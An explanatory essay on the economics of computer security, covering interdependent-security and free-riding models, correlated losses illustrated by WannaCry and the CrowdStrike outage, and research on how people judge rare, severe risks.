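The 280 consists of 200 from the risk at home and 80 from the risk next door. The second figure is 80 rather than 100 because the loss can happen only once in the model, and there is already a 20% chance that it started at home. Protection saves me 200 if the other party also protects, but only 180 if they don't, because it then reduces my expected cost from 280 to 100. The outcome depends on the price of protection.

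- Below 180, both parties protect, whatever they expect from each other.
- Between 180 and 200, there are two equilibria: both protect or neither does.
- Between 200 and 280, neither protects, although both would be better off if both did.
- Above 280, neither protects, and they are right not to.

When protection costs 185, each party is willing to protect if it expects the other to do so. If neither protects, each expects to lose 280, which is 95 more than protection costs, yet neither would gain by protecting alone. A believable promise to protect from one party is enough to get both to do so.

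If protection costs 240, a mutual promise to buy it won't work. Each party would save 40 if both bought protection, but either could then save another 40 by breaking the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting even though both are worse off when both defect. They need a penalty or some other outside incentive to keep the agreement.

The range with two equilibria exists only because the loss can't happen twice. If losses added up, protection would save 200 whatever the neighbour did, so neither party would have a reason to wait for the other. The assumption is sensible for a plane, and fairly sensible for a company's secret designs, where a second thief does less damage than the first. It fits less well when the main loss is the time spent cleaning a computer, because two infections in a year can take twice as long to clean up as one.

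The incentive to protect a computer can almost disappear in a large network. An intruder who enters through one computer may be able to reach all the others, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. With the same numbers as before, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for this case makes protection worth 200 · 0.9^(*n* − 1) to someone on a network of *n* computers where nobody else is protected. That is about 77 with ten computers and about 1 with fifty. If everybody else is protected, protection is worth 200 whatever the size of the network. These figures assume that each unprotected machine keeps its 10% chance of infecting each of the others as the network grows. That might be roughly true inside one company, but it can't be true of the whole internet.

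### When a few careful people bring the rest along

If a group is stuck in the worse of two equilibria, persuading only a few people to protect themselves may move everybody to the better one. This effect, called tipping, occurs because protection becomes worthwhile for the others once enough people have it.

*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther 2004), a more general treatment of the problem, works through an example with three airlines. Screening costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3. If airline 3 doesn't screen, each of the others has a 30% chance of receiving a bomb from it, compared with 10% from each other. (Real risks are far smaller.) When no airline screens, screening is worth 63 each to airlines 1 and 2, and 162 to airline 3. This is less than it would cost them, so none of them starts.

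Suppose a regulator requires airline 3 to screen. Airlines 1 and 2 then face less danger from outside, which raises the value of screening to 90 for each of them. Screening costs them 85 each, so both start doing it voluntarily. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3. Airlines 1 and 2 could pay for all of airline 3's screening and still be much better off.

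The change can also spread one airline at a time. If airline 2's screening cost is 95, it doesn't follow airline 3 immediately, because screening is still worth only 90 to airline 2. But airline 1 does follow, which raises the value of screening for airline 2 to 100, so airline 2 then joins. Heal and Kunreuther call this cascading.

Tipping can happen only if protection is still worthwhile for an individual owner once everyone else is protected. Most infected home routers don't meet this condition, because cleaning one isn't worth the owner's time however careful the neighbours are. A company with valuable files has much more at stake and may well start taking precautions once its suppliers and partners do.

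A further condition is that neighbours' neglect must make my precaution less useful, and this often isn't true of patches. A patch closes a flaw whether the attack comes from a criminal's server or a neighbour's computer. It therefore works more like a vaccine, and Heal and Kunreuther treat vaccination as a separate kind of problem. A fully effective vaccine protects me even if everybody around me is ill, and I need it less as more people get vaccinated. Some people therefore get vaccinated while others free ride on them, and persuading more people to get vaccinated won't tip the rest into doing the same.

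Office passwords are closer to the airline case. A strong password doesn't protect shared files if a colleague's weak one also opens them. Whether careful users encourage or discourage care in others therefore depends a lot on the precaution.

### Preventing a loss or insuring against it

People can also prepare for an attack without trying to prevent it. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang give each person two options: protection, such as a firewall or a patch, which makes a successful attack less likely, and self-insurance, such as a backup, which reduces the loss if an attack succeeds. Only protection can also benefit the rest of the network.

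Suppose 100 people under total effort each face an expected loss of 200. Full protection costs 50 per person and a full backup costs 60. The group should choose protection, since nobody loses anything if everybody pays 50. But one person's protection reduces the network's risk by only a hundredth, which is worth 2 to that person, so in equilibrium everyone buys only a backup.

This mistake is small for the users themselves, who each pay 60 when 50 would have been enough, but it may be disastrous for everyone else. A backup can restore the owner's files, but it doesn't stop the infected computer from flooding a website or hiding a thief's location.

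Self-insurance, such as a backup, lowers the owner's loss *H* but not strangers' loss *E*. Suppose an infection costs the owner $200 and strangers $1,000, and a $5 precaution lowers the chance of infection by four percentage points. The precaution saves the owner $8 on average, so it is worth taking. If a backup halves the owner's loss, the precaution saves only $4, so the owner sensibly drops it and strangers lose an extra $40 on average.

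Backups can also undermine cooperation when security depends on the weakest link. With the same prices, everybody would choose protection if they were sure that all the others would, but Grossklags and colleagues write that the "slightest rumor" of one defector can make protection collapse. If each of the other 99 people has a 1% chance of leaving their computer completely unprotected, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. Protection then costs a person 50 plus an expected loss of 126, while the backup still costs 60. The backup becomes the better choice once each of the others has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaving their computer unprotected.

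They also conclude that nobody will protect the network when only the best effort counts, but this overlooks an equilibrium in their own payoffs. If protection costs less than both a backup and the expected loss, one person can protect the network while the rest free-ride, and nobody gains by changing. The difficulty is that 100 identical people have no obvious way to choose who does it.

Buying insurance doesn't solve the problem either. Kunreuther and Heal point out that an insurer normally covers its own customers' losses, whoever caused them. It has a reason to offer discounts for precautions that reduce those losses, but not for precautions that protect people insured elsewhere. A single insurer covering everybody would have a reason to reward both, because it would pay for all the damage.

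### Which case fits which threat

The weakest-link model best describes an organisation whose computers trust each other. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of an intruder who uses one weak password to get past a company's outer defences and can then move around inside. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008), a longer paper by the same researchers, adds that a connection between two computers is only as secure as the less secure computer.

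Security depends on the best single effort when the system has spares. If many computers hold copies of a document, a censor has to remove every copy, so one well-defended machine can keep it available. Finding software flaws is partly similar, since one skilled person who reports a flaw to the manufacturer can help millions of users, though those users still have to install the patch.

Botnet floods are closer to the total-effort case, because the size of a flood depends on how many devices the attacker controls. But Varian's calculation is too optimistic for them, because the people in his example want the shared system to work. The owner of an infected router may never use the website it attacks, and someone who gains nothing from the outcome makes no effort. Free riding and external harm are separate problems, and both affect the security of home devices.

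Many criminals don't care whose computer they control, as long as it is easy to take over. Grossklags and colleagues model this as a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker hits only the least protected people. Everyone then wants to be slightly more secure than somebody else, and in nearly all versions of the game people spend more on security than would be best for the group. A planner would do better to leave one machine exposed as a decoy and protect the others only minimally.

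Kunreuther and Heal draw a comparison with burglar alarms. A sign advertising an alarm may send the burglar next door, so one household's caution can harm another. Hidden protection can help other people instead. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) on Lojack, a concealed device for tracing stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it makes stealing any car riskier, and buyers receive less than a tenth of the total benefit.

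### Why most careless users escape harm

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that the common claim among security specialists that security is only as strong as its weakest link is wrong for most ordinary users. At the time, about two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most of the security advice they received. In one survey, 90% reused passwords across accounts. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. If attackers reliably found everyone's weakest point, that figure should have been much higher.

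The saying combines two claims. The first is that an attacker will find the weakest of one person's defences, so a strong password is useless to someone who falls for phishing. The second, which is Varian's case, is that the least careful person determines the security of the whole group. Florêncio and Herley mainly attack the first claim, but their explanation also counts against the second, since they think careful users protect careless ones.

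They argue that with two billion users, there can't be a criminal patiently testing all of each user's defences. Most attackers who want money therefore try the same trick on huge numbers of people, and it has to be profitable on average, not just work on somebody.

The paper's best example is someone who uses their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, software can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account per million people. If that account holds $100, a criminal has to investigate a million people to get $100. If 100 criminals have the same idea, they average $1 each. The percentages are made up, but the example shows how a password that looks very weak can be unprofitable to attack.

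Careless users then free-ride on careful ones. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to launch against a million people and earns $100 from each victim. If 60 of the million are vulnerable, it would bring in only $6,000, so criminals abandon it and all 60 stay safe. If 110 are vulnerable, it brings in $11,000 and all 110 become victims. People who join the careless group notice no danger until the attack becomes profitable, when the whole group is at risk at once. Extra effort by someone already safe makes no difference.

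This weakens part of Herley's original argument, which treated the losses of actual victims as the most a precaution could be worth. If careful users are the reason an attack isn't profitable, their precautions prevent losses that don't appear in any statistics. The commenter on Schneier's blog made a similar point about phishing. The theory still supports rational neglect for an individual, who usually can't make an attack profitable alone, but it gives less support to the idea that everyone could safely neglect the same precaution.

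It also implies that variety in passwords protects people. If some users choose their dog's name, others a football team and others a birthday, there may be no single guess that works often enough to be worth trying. Advice that moves millions of people from different bad habits to the same slightly better one could in principle make them easier to attack.

How much of the missing harm this explains is uncertain. Florêncio and Herley also credit banks that stop fraudulent transfers, and they don't measure how much is due to banks and how much to users. Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that stealing passwords is often easier than turning them into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices, called money mules, to receive the money and forward it in a form that can't be reversed. If the supply of mules limits theft, careless customers are free-riding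 mostly on their bank. The total harm can also be very large even when most people are safe, since 5% of two billion people would be 100 million victims a year.

Florêncio and Herley consider only consumers attacked for money by strangers. They leave out businesses, personal enemies and attackers who want one particular victim. They also leave out criminals who use someone's computer to send spam without harming its owner, which excludes most of the botnet problem. So the paper gives good reason to doubt that every careless user will become a victim, but it doesn't show that other people are safe from attacks by those users' devices.

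The conclusion also depends on what attacks cost. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, another of Herley's papers, distinguishes attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach from those that need work on each victim. The second kind reaches far fewer people, so the criminal has to find unusually profitable targets. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the criminal must find some visible trait 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else.

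Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could do much of this work cheaply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that these models let criminals tailor attacks to each user, for instance by setting a ransom based on what is on the victim's computer. In May 2025 some of these attacks still cost too much to run widely, but they become more affordable as models get cheaper. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that used about $0.70 of model time per run, and predicts that criminals will target smaller victims who were previously not worth attacking.

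Lower costs will make only some attacks profitable. Trying the dog's-name attack on a million people at 70 cents each would cost $700,000 and open one $100 account. But an attack that earns $100 from one person in every hundred brings in an average of $1 per attempt, so it makes a profit at 70 cents and would lose money if each target took even ten minutes of paid work. The people with the most to lose from this change are those who have been safe only because attacking them took too much paid work to be profitable.

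## Losses that strike many people at once

Losses are correlated when a shared cause tends to make them strike many people at once. House fires mostly happen one at a time, while an earthquake can damage every house in a city within a minute. Correlation is different from external harm. After the earthquake, each household might pay only for its own repairs and damage nobody else's house. The city can still be much worse off than if the same damage had been spread over a century, because there aren't enough builders to repair everything at once.

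### A million users and one shared flaw

Suppose a million people each have a 0.1% chance per year of an infection that costs them 10 hours. If the infections are independent, about 1,000 people are infected each year, and the number nearly always falls between 900 and 1,100. The average loss is 36 seconds per user per year. By Herley's condition, a precaution that takes two minutes a year isn't worth the effort, even if it always works.

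Now suppose that all million people use the same software and that, once in a thousand years on average, an attacker exploits a flaw in it to infect everybody. Each person's chance of infection is still 0.1% a year. If each victim loses 10 hours as before, the average loss is still 36 seconds a year, so correlation alone changes neither the private test nor the social test.

But a million simultaneous victims will probably lose more than 10 hours each. Suppose repair shops can fix 10,000 computers a week, and owners lose an hour for every week without a working computer. When infections are independent, about 20 people need help each week and nobody waits. After the shared attack, the queue takes 100 weeks to clear, so the average victim waits 50 weeks and loses 60 hours instead of 10. The average loss rises to 3.6 minutes per user per year, which makes the two-minute precaution worthwhile.

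The queue also creates external harm, even though nobody infects anybody else. Each victim delays the people further back by a combined 50 hours. If nobody else takes precautions, one that takes five minutes a year saves its user only 3.6 minutes, but it saves 6.6 minutes when other people's shorter waits are included. It is therefore worthwhile socially but not privately. Once about 270,000 people have taken it, the queue is short enough that one more person taking it would save less than five minutes in total.

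Banks and hospitals also have limited capacity. A bank that can easily refund 1,000 customers might not survive refunding a million, and the assumption that victims get their money back would then fail when the most people needed refunds. A hospital can send patients to a nearby hospital only if that hospital's computers still work.

Even so, correlation doesn't make every precaution worthwhile. In this example, a precaution that took a minute a day would break even only if the average victim lost about 6,100 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

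### The limits of insurance

People usually insure against rare, severe losses, but insurance is much harder to provide when the losses are correlated. At Herley's figure of $14.50 an hour, an insurer covering all million users would expect to pay out $145,000 a year. If infections were independent, an extra 10% in reserve would be enough to cover claims in almost any year. With the shared flaw, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $145 million at once, even if nobody loses more than 10 hours. If keeping that $145 million available costs 5% a year, customers have to pay $7.25 million a year for it, which is 50 times their average losses.

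A single insurer covering everybody would have a reason to reward precautions that protect other people. But if an attack hit all its customers at once, it could not use premiums from unaffected customers to pay the victims' claims.

Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance*, distinguish correlated failures within one firm from correlated failures across all the firms an insurer covers. If a firm's computers tend to fail together, its worst losses are larger, which gives it more reason to want insurance. If many firms tend to fail together, the insurer has to charge more. A dishonest employee can damage many of one firm's systems without affecting other firms, so this risk is fairly easy to insure. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, can damage many systems within a firm and spread to many other firms. Firms may therefore most want insurance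 against the attacks that insurers find hardest to cover.

There was little hard evidence about how strong these correlations were. Böhme and Kataria made rough estimates using attack records from decoy computers, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, a summary of another of their papers.

### Why losses coincide

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) gives two main reasons why losses coincide. Many firms may have the same weakness, perhaps because they use the same software or server. Harm can also spread between connected firms, as with a worm. A supplier can also be a shared weakness, since one mistake there can reach all its customers.

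Popular software carries extra risk because criminals prefer to attack common products and a worm that targets one finds its next victim more easily. Freedom to Tinker (2004) calls this extra risk a "monoculture penalty."

Suppose a worm exploits a software flaw, and each infected computer tries to infect three others at random before its owner cleans it. If 90% of computers have the flaw, each infection causes 2.7 more on average and the outbreak grows. If only 30% have it, each causes 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Patching reduces the share of vulnerable computers just as using different software does, so people who don't patch help keep the outbreak going. But if each infected computer tries several thousand others before anybody stops it, the worm can spread even if only one in a thousand has the flaw.

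### The monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers dangerously alike. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Keeping spare machines is the usual protection against breakdowns, but spares don't help if the same attack can reach them all. Geer and colleagues concluded that society needed several kinds of computer and that governments should act against Microsoft's dominance.

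One of the seven authors, the security writer Bruce Schneier, later found serious weaknesses in this argument. Schneier (2010) points out in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thinks two or three operating systems would provide very little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato grown in South America. An organisation that used several operating systems would need more expertise, and an attacker might need to break into only one.

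Dave Aucsmith makes a similar objection about cost in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003). He observes that airlines standardise their fleets because uniform fleets are cheaper to run and maintain, even though a design fault could ground every aircraft of one type. Lower costs are a good reason to accept some correlated risk, but they don't make the risk small.

Uniformity can also make each computer safer. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to give its desktop computers virtually identical software. Participants concluded that this would protect against attacks on badly chosen settings, because experts could get one standard set right. But it would make attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging, because the same attack would work on all the computers.

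The workshop recommended going ahead with the plan and adding artificial variety, for example by having each computer arrange a program's memory differently. An attack that relies on a particular arrangement then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. The crash protects secrets, but people who urgently need the program still can't use it.

Standard security advice involves the same trade-off. If everyone adopts the same good settings, each person is less likely to suffer a loss, but the remaining losses are more likely to strike many people at once.

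### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that locked people out of their computers and demanded a ransom. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. England's National Health Service (NHS) suffered badly, though it wasn't a specific target.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that hospitals could have protected themselves fairly easily. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and on 17 March and again on 28 April the health service's technology body, NHS Digital, had told hospitals to install it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Some scanners ran the older Windows XP, which hospitals couldn't update themselves, but they could have disconnected the scanners from the rest of the network. Better firewall settings would also have kept the worm out of unpatched computers.

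WannaCry exploited a weakness in Windows file sharing, which let it spread automatically in some cases. It also spread over the broadband network linking NHS sites. It infected 595 family doctors' practices and 34 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services.

Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected. Some had shut down their own systems as a precaution, while others couldn't get records or test results from an infected trust. WannaCry therefore combined correlated loss with external harm, much of it to patients, who had no say in whether a hospital installed the patch. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,500 appointments and identified at least 139 patients who lost an urgent appointment for possible cancer. Five trusts had to divert ambulances.

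The rest of the health service made up for much of the disruption. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, but total admissions across all trusts didn't change significantly. They valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. They also report the health department's much higher estimate of about £19 million in lost output and £73 million to recover data and restore systems.

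Ghafur and colleagues calculate that the lost activity would have been worth £35 million if WannaCry had infected every trust. That figure assumes each trust would have been affected as badly as the 34 that were infected. It is probably too low, because those 34 had working hospitals nearby that could take their patients. The outcome also depended on luck, since a researcher found a way on the evening of the first day to stop WannaCry from locking computers.

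The evidence on deaths is mixed. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher in 2017. Such indexes usually set the average at 100. If this one does, a one-week attack would have had to raise deaths that week to nearly five times normal to cause the difference. Other differences between affected and unaffected hospitals are a more likely explanation.

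### The CrowdStrike outage

WannaCry harmed organisations that hadn't updated their computers, but an update caused the outage of 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for Falcon, its program for protecting business computers, to millions of machines at once. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices.

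According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included some at airlines and hospitals. The harm depends heavily on which computers fail, and important organisations often buy the same products, so Schneier's observation that the Storm worm reached only a small share of its possible victims is not very reassuring.

Repairs were slow because someone had to work on each computer in person. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

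Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for disruption at American hospitals and detected it at 759 of the 2,232 for which they had data. Of the 1,098 affected services they examined, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing records and medical images and for monitoring unborn babies. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

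The update probably caused most of the disruption, though some of it may have had other causes. One set of scans, which checked connections to patient records, detected 128 outages that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. None of the scans can show whether any patient came to harm.

So if everyone follows the advice to keep software updated, they also run the risk that one compromised update will harm many of them at once. Criminals may already have exploited this. If the operators of the Aisuru botnet did take over Totolink's update server in 2025, the owners who updated most promptly were the most exposed.

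This danger doesn't mean that people should put off updates. Suppliers can reduce it by sending each update to a small group first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected devices and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staggering updates leaves some people unprotected for longer, but the delay can be short. NHS Digital's first warning came eight weeks before WannaCry, so hospitals could have tested the patch on a few computers for several days and still had plenty of time to install it everywhere. Staggering also provides some of the benefit of variety without making anybody maintain several operating systems. It would protect less against a malicious update that stayed inactive until everyone had installed it.

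### From average harm to total harm

Herley estimates the total benefit of a precaution by adding up the losses it would prevent across all users. This works if each victim's loss doesn't depend on how many other victims there are, and if past losses are a fair guide to future ones. Phishing fits both assumptions reasonably well, because criminals trick people throughout the year and the victims don't usually overwhelm their banks.

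A shared flaw can violate both. In the example of a million users, there is a 99% chance that ten years of records would contain no victims. Anyone who estimated the risk from such records would put it at zero and see every precaution against it as worthless.

Correlation also weakens Herley's reply to specialists who warn about worst cases. If a fraction *p* of users become victims each year, a victim's loss is 1/*p* times the average loss per user, or about 270 times for phishing. Herley argues that users are right to care about the average, because the worst case so rarely happens to them. Society can reason the same way when losses are independent, since only a few people suffer their worst case in any year. But if many users share a flaw, they can all suffer their worst case on the same day, so a small average loss per user no longer means the harm to society will be manageable.

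This makes little difference to Herley's case against spending a minute a day reading web addresses, because that time is worth far more than the money lost to phishing. It matters much more for patches, which may take only a few minutes to install and often fix a flaw that millions of computers share.

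## Whether people judge rare, severe losses correctly

Herley's argument also depends on users judging danger about as well as experts do. Herley thinks they judge it better, because specialists talk about the worst case while users respond to what usually happens. At worst, someone who ignores a certificate warning has money stolen and spends a long time sorting it out, but nearly always the only result is a few more annoying warnings.

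The worst-case harm is 1/*p* times the average harm, where *p* is the share of users who become victims each year. For phishing, this ratio is about 270. Herley concludes that specialists who describe the worst case greatly exaggerate the value of their advice.

The ratio is correct, but it applies equally to dangers that most people take seriously. If fire destroys one house in 1,000 each year, an owner whose house burns down loses 1,000 times the average, which is no reason to go without a smoke alarm. The 1/*p* argument shows that the worst case is a poor guide to how much effort a precaution deserves, but not that users know roughly what *p* is.

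Herley's evidence that people judge rare, severe losses correctly is mostly their behaviour. Users ignore security advice, apparently without coming to much harm, so he infers that they have considered it and decided it is not worth the effort. But someone who skips a precaution may have judged the risk well, underestimated it or never thought about it, and the behaviour is the same in all three cases.

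Critics who say that people misjudge rare, severe losses could mean that people get the probability wrong, or that they know the probability but give it too much or too little weight when they choose. They could also mean that people's judgement is fine, but the average loss is the wrong measure when a loss would ruin them. In that case Herley's condition needs correcting, because a careful person would sensibly take precautions that fail it.

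### When a loss would be ruinous

Taken literally, Herley's condition implies that almost nobody should buy home insurance. An insurer has to charge more than its average payout to cover its expenses, so its customers pay more than the loss they expect to avoid. Most economists don't consider this irrational. The customers are risk averse, meaning they would rather lose a small sum for certain than take a small chance of losing most of what they own.

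*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) traces the usual explanation to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed that an extra dollar is worth less to someone the more they already have. A common way to express this is to measure how well off people are by the natural logarithm of their wealth.

Suppose someone has $50,000 and a 0.1% chance each year of losing 90% of it. The expected loss is $45. The most they should pay to remove the risk is the amount *x* that leaves them equally well off either way:

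ln(50,000 − *x*) = 0.999 · ln(50,000) + 0.001 · ln(5,000)

This gives an *x* of about $115, more than two and a half times the expected loss.

A difference of that size can reverse Herley's conclusion. A precaution that takes a minute a day uses about $88 worth of time a year at his figure of $14.50 an hour. If it removed this risk completely, it would fail his condition because $88 is more than $45, but a risk-averse person should take it because $88 is less than $115.

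The size of the possible loss matters a great deal. The table keeps the wealth at $50,000 and the yearly chance at 0.1%.

| Possible loss | Expected loss per year | Most worth paying to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| $145 | 14.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| $25,000 | $25 | $35 |
| $45,000 | $45 | $115 |
| $49,500 | $49.50 | $230 |

The first row is the value of the 10 hours that Herley assumes a phishing victim loses. Risk aversion hardly matters for a loss that small. At phishing's rate of 0.37% a year, it would add less than a tenth of a cent to an expected loss of 54 cents. So if Herley's estimate of the victim's loss is about right, risk aversion does not justify the advice to spend a minute a day reading web addresses.

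The $115 figure also depends on the person having no wealth or future income beyond the $50,000. A young worker with the same savings and future earnings worth $500,000 today could recover from losing $45,000, so avoiding the risk is worth only about $47 to them. A retired person living on savings can't earn the money back, so $115 is much closer to the right figure for them.

Bank refunds make ruin less likely, but they don't rule it out. The American rule that Herley cites limits customers' liability for transfers they didn't authorise, but it may not cover customers whom a criminal tricks into sending the money themselves. A pensioner in that position could lose most of their savings, so an average based on 10 hours of clean-up is a poor guide to how careful they should be.

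### What people learn from experience

Risk aversion explains why people might sensibly take more precautions than Herley's condition requires, but this explanation assumes they know the probability of a loss. Most people can't learn it from their own experience, because at a rate of 0.37% a year, about 96% of them will go ten years without a phishing loss. Even someone with 20 friends who report every phishing loss has a 48% chance of hearing about none in ten years.

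Herley credits users with the "wisdom of the crowd", which often works because individual errors cancel out when averaged. But each person acts on their own estimate of risk, not the average. Suppose everybody estimates their risk from their own past ten years. About 96% would put it at zero, and the others, who have had at least one loss, would put it at 10% a year or more, at least 27 times the true rate. The average of these estimates is correct, but nearly everybody's own estimate is too low.

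Hertwig and colleagues tested how people choose when they have to learn the odds for themselves. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles that paid in points worth two cents each. Half read a description of the odds. The other half could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real.

One of the choices resembles a decision about a security precaution. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned the odds from the buttons. Across all six choices, the two groups' answers differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

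Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) found much the same in an earlier experiment, in which people learned by choosing repeatedly and seeing the result each time. One button always paid $3. The other paid $4 80% of the time and otherwise nothing. Across all trials, participants chose the riskier button 63% of the time. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same odds to people in 1979, only 20% chose the gamble.

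According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people who read a description of a gamble choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. People who learn the odds from experience tend to choose as if rare events were rarer than they are. This matters for security because hardly anybody reads a description of their odds of being hacked, so people go by what has happened to them.

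Part of the reason is that people don't look for long. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total before deciding, and 78% saw the rare result less often than its true probability would predict. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and risking a loss of 32. All 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

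Recent results also had more influence than older ones. The second half of a student's button presses predicted 75% of their final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few results a person has seen, so people who rely on recent results tend to neglect it even if they have plenty of experience.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is due to sampling error. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar (2006) attributed the effect to it, arguing that people who have seen too few rare events sensibly conclude that such events are rarer than they are. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error is not the full explanation. Participants in experiments like Barron and Erev's may choose as many as 400 times, according to the review *Description- versus experience-based choice*, so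 few of them can have missed an outcome with a 20% chance.

Accurate figures should help a lot if Fox and Hadar are right that people mainly have the wrong probability. They may help less if people also underweight rare events that they have seen as often as their probability predicts. For phishing, sampling error alone could explain most of the misjudgment, because phishing catches fewer than one person in 250 a year, far below the 20% probability that Hertwig and colleagues still counted as rare.

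A bad experience doesn't reliably correct the mistake either. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), which compares people with AI systems, describes the underweighting of rare events as one of the most robust findings in this research. It also reports that after a rare event occurs, people first behave as if it had become less likely to happen again, and are most wary of it only 12 to 15 choices later.

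### Why people don't insure against disasters

Insurance provides evidence from outside the laboratory and involves much larger losses. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) begin *Neglecting Disaster* with the common observation that people often fail to insure against unlikely but severe losses, even at favourable prices. Risk-averse people who knew the odds should be eager to buy insurance at those prices.

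Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that people who don't insure against rare, severe losses may be rational, because finding out the true probability of such a loss takes effort. If the expected benefit is too small to justify that effort, they won't look into it and won't buy insurance.

Suppose a flood would cost a homeowner $20,000 and insurance costs $50 a year. One house in 100 has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and the others are safe, but owners don't know which kind they have. Across all houses, the expected loss is only $2 a year, so buying insurance without checking the risk looks like a waste. Owners at risk would save $150 a year on average by insuring. But an owner has only a 1% chance of being one of them, so checking is worth $1.50 a year. If checking takes an hour of the owner's time, valued at $14.50, it would take almost ten years to pay for itself.

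Many owners would therefore sensibly not check, and those at risk would go without insurance that costs a quarter of their expected loss. (Risk aversion would make checking more attractive, but not by enough to change the result for most people with substantial savings.)

Applied to computer security, this supports Herley's conclusion but contradicts his premise. Users may be right not to investigate every danger that specialists warn them about, but they then don't know which dangers are serious, so some will skip precautions they would take if they knew the odds. One possible remedy is for somebody else to find out the odds once and tell everyone. Kunreuther and Pauly point out that insurers and state regulators can help overcome the same obstacle.

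People may also ignore very small probabilities. *Preference for insuring against probable small losses* describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This is the opposite of what risk aversion predicts. One explanation considered in the paper is that people don't protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold.

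This seems to conflict with prospect theory, which predicts that people worry too much about a small probability described to them. But Kahneman and Tversky allowed for both reactions, writing that people either ignore or overweight highly unlikely events. Kunreuther and Pauly likewise conclude in *Insurance Decision-Making and Market Behavior* (2005) that many people lack insurance worth buying while others pay for cover they don't seem to need. So a mistake about a rare loss isn't necessarily neglect.

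### An experiment with a simulated bank account

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, by Elissa Redmiles, Michelle Mazurek and John Dickerson, is the most direct test of whether people make rational security choices. They recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them accounts at a simulated bank. Each round lasted five days, and participants kept whatever was in the account at the end, up to $5.

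Some participants started with $5 and had to log in every day to keep it. Others started with $1 and could earn another dollar a day by logging in. A program "hacked" accounts at random, and participants whose accounts were hacked lost all the money in them. The researchers told participants in advance that the risk of being hacked was 1%, 20% or 50%. They also offered two-factor login, which required a texted code as well as a password, and said it would prevent either 50% or 90% of hacks.

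Redmiles and colleagues counted two-factor login as optimal if its expected savings were worth more than the time it took. They valued time at $4.97 an hour, an estimate of what people earn on Mechanical Turk. With a 1% risk and 50% protection, two-factor login would save 1% × 50% × $5, or 2.5 cents. That is worth about 18 seconds, which isn't long enough to set it up and type in the codes for five days. With a 50% risk and the same protection, it would save $1.25, which is worth about 15 minutes.

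Of the 125 people who completed the first round, 48% chose optimally. In the second round, with 107 people and newly assigned risks, 58% did. They performed worst when the risk was lowest.

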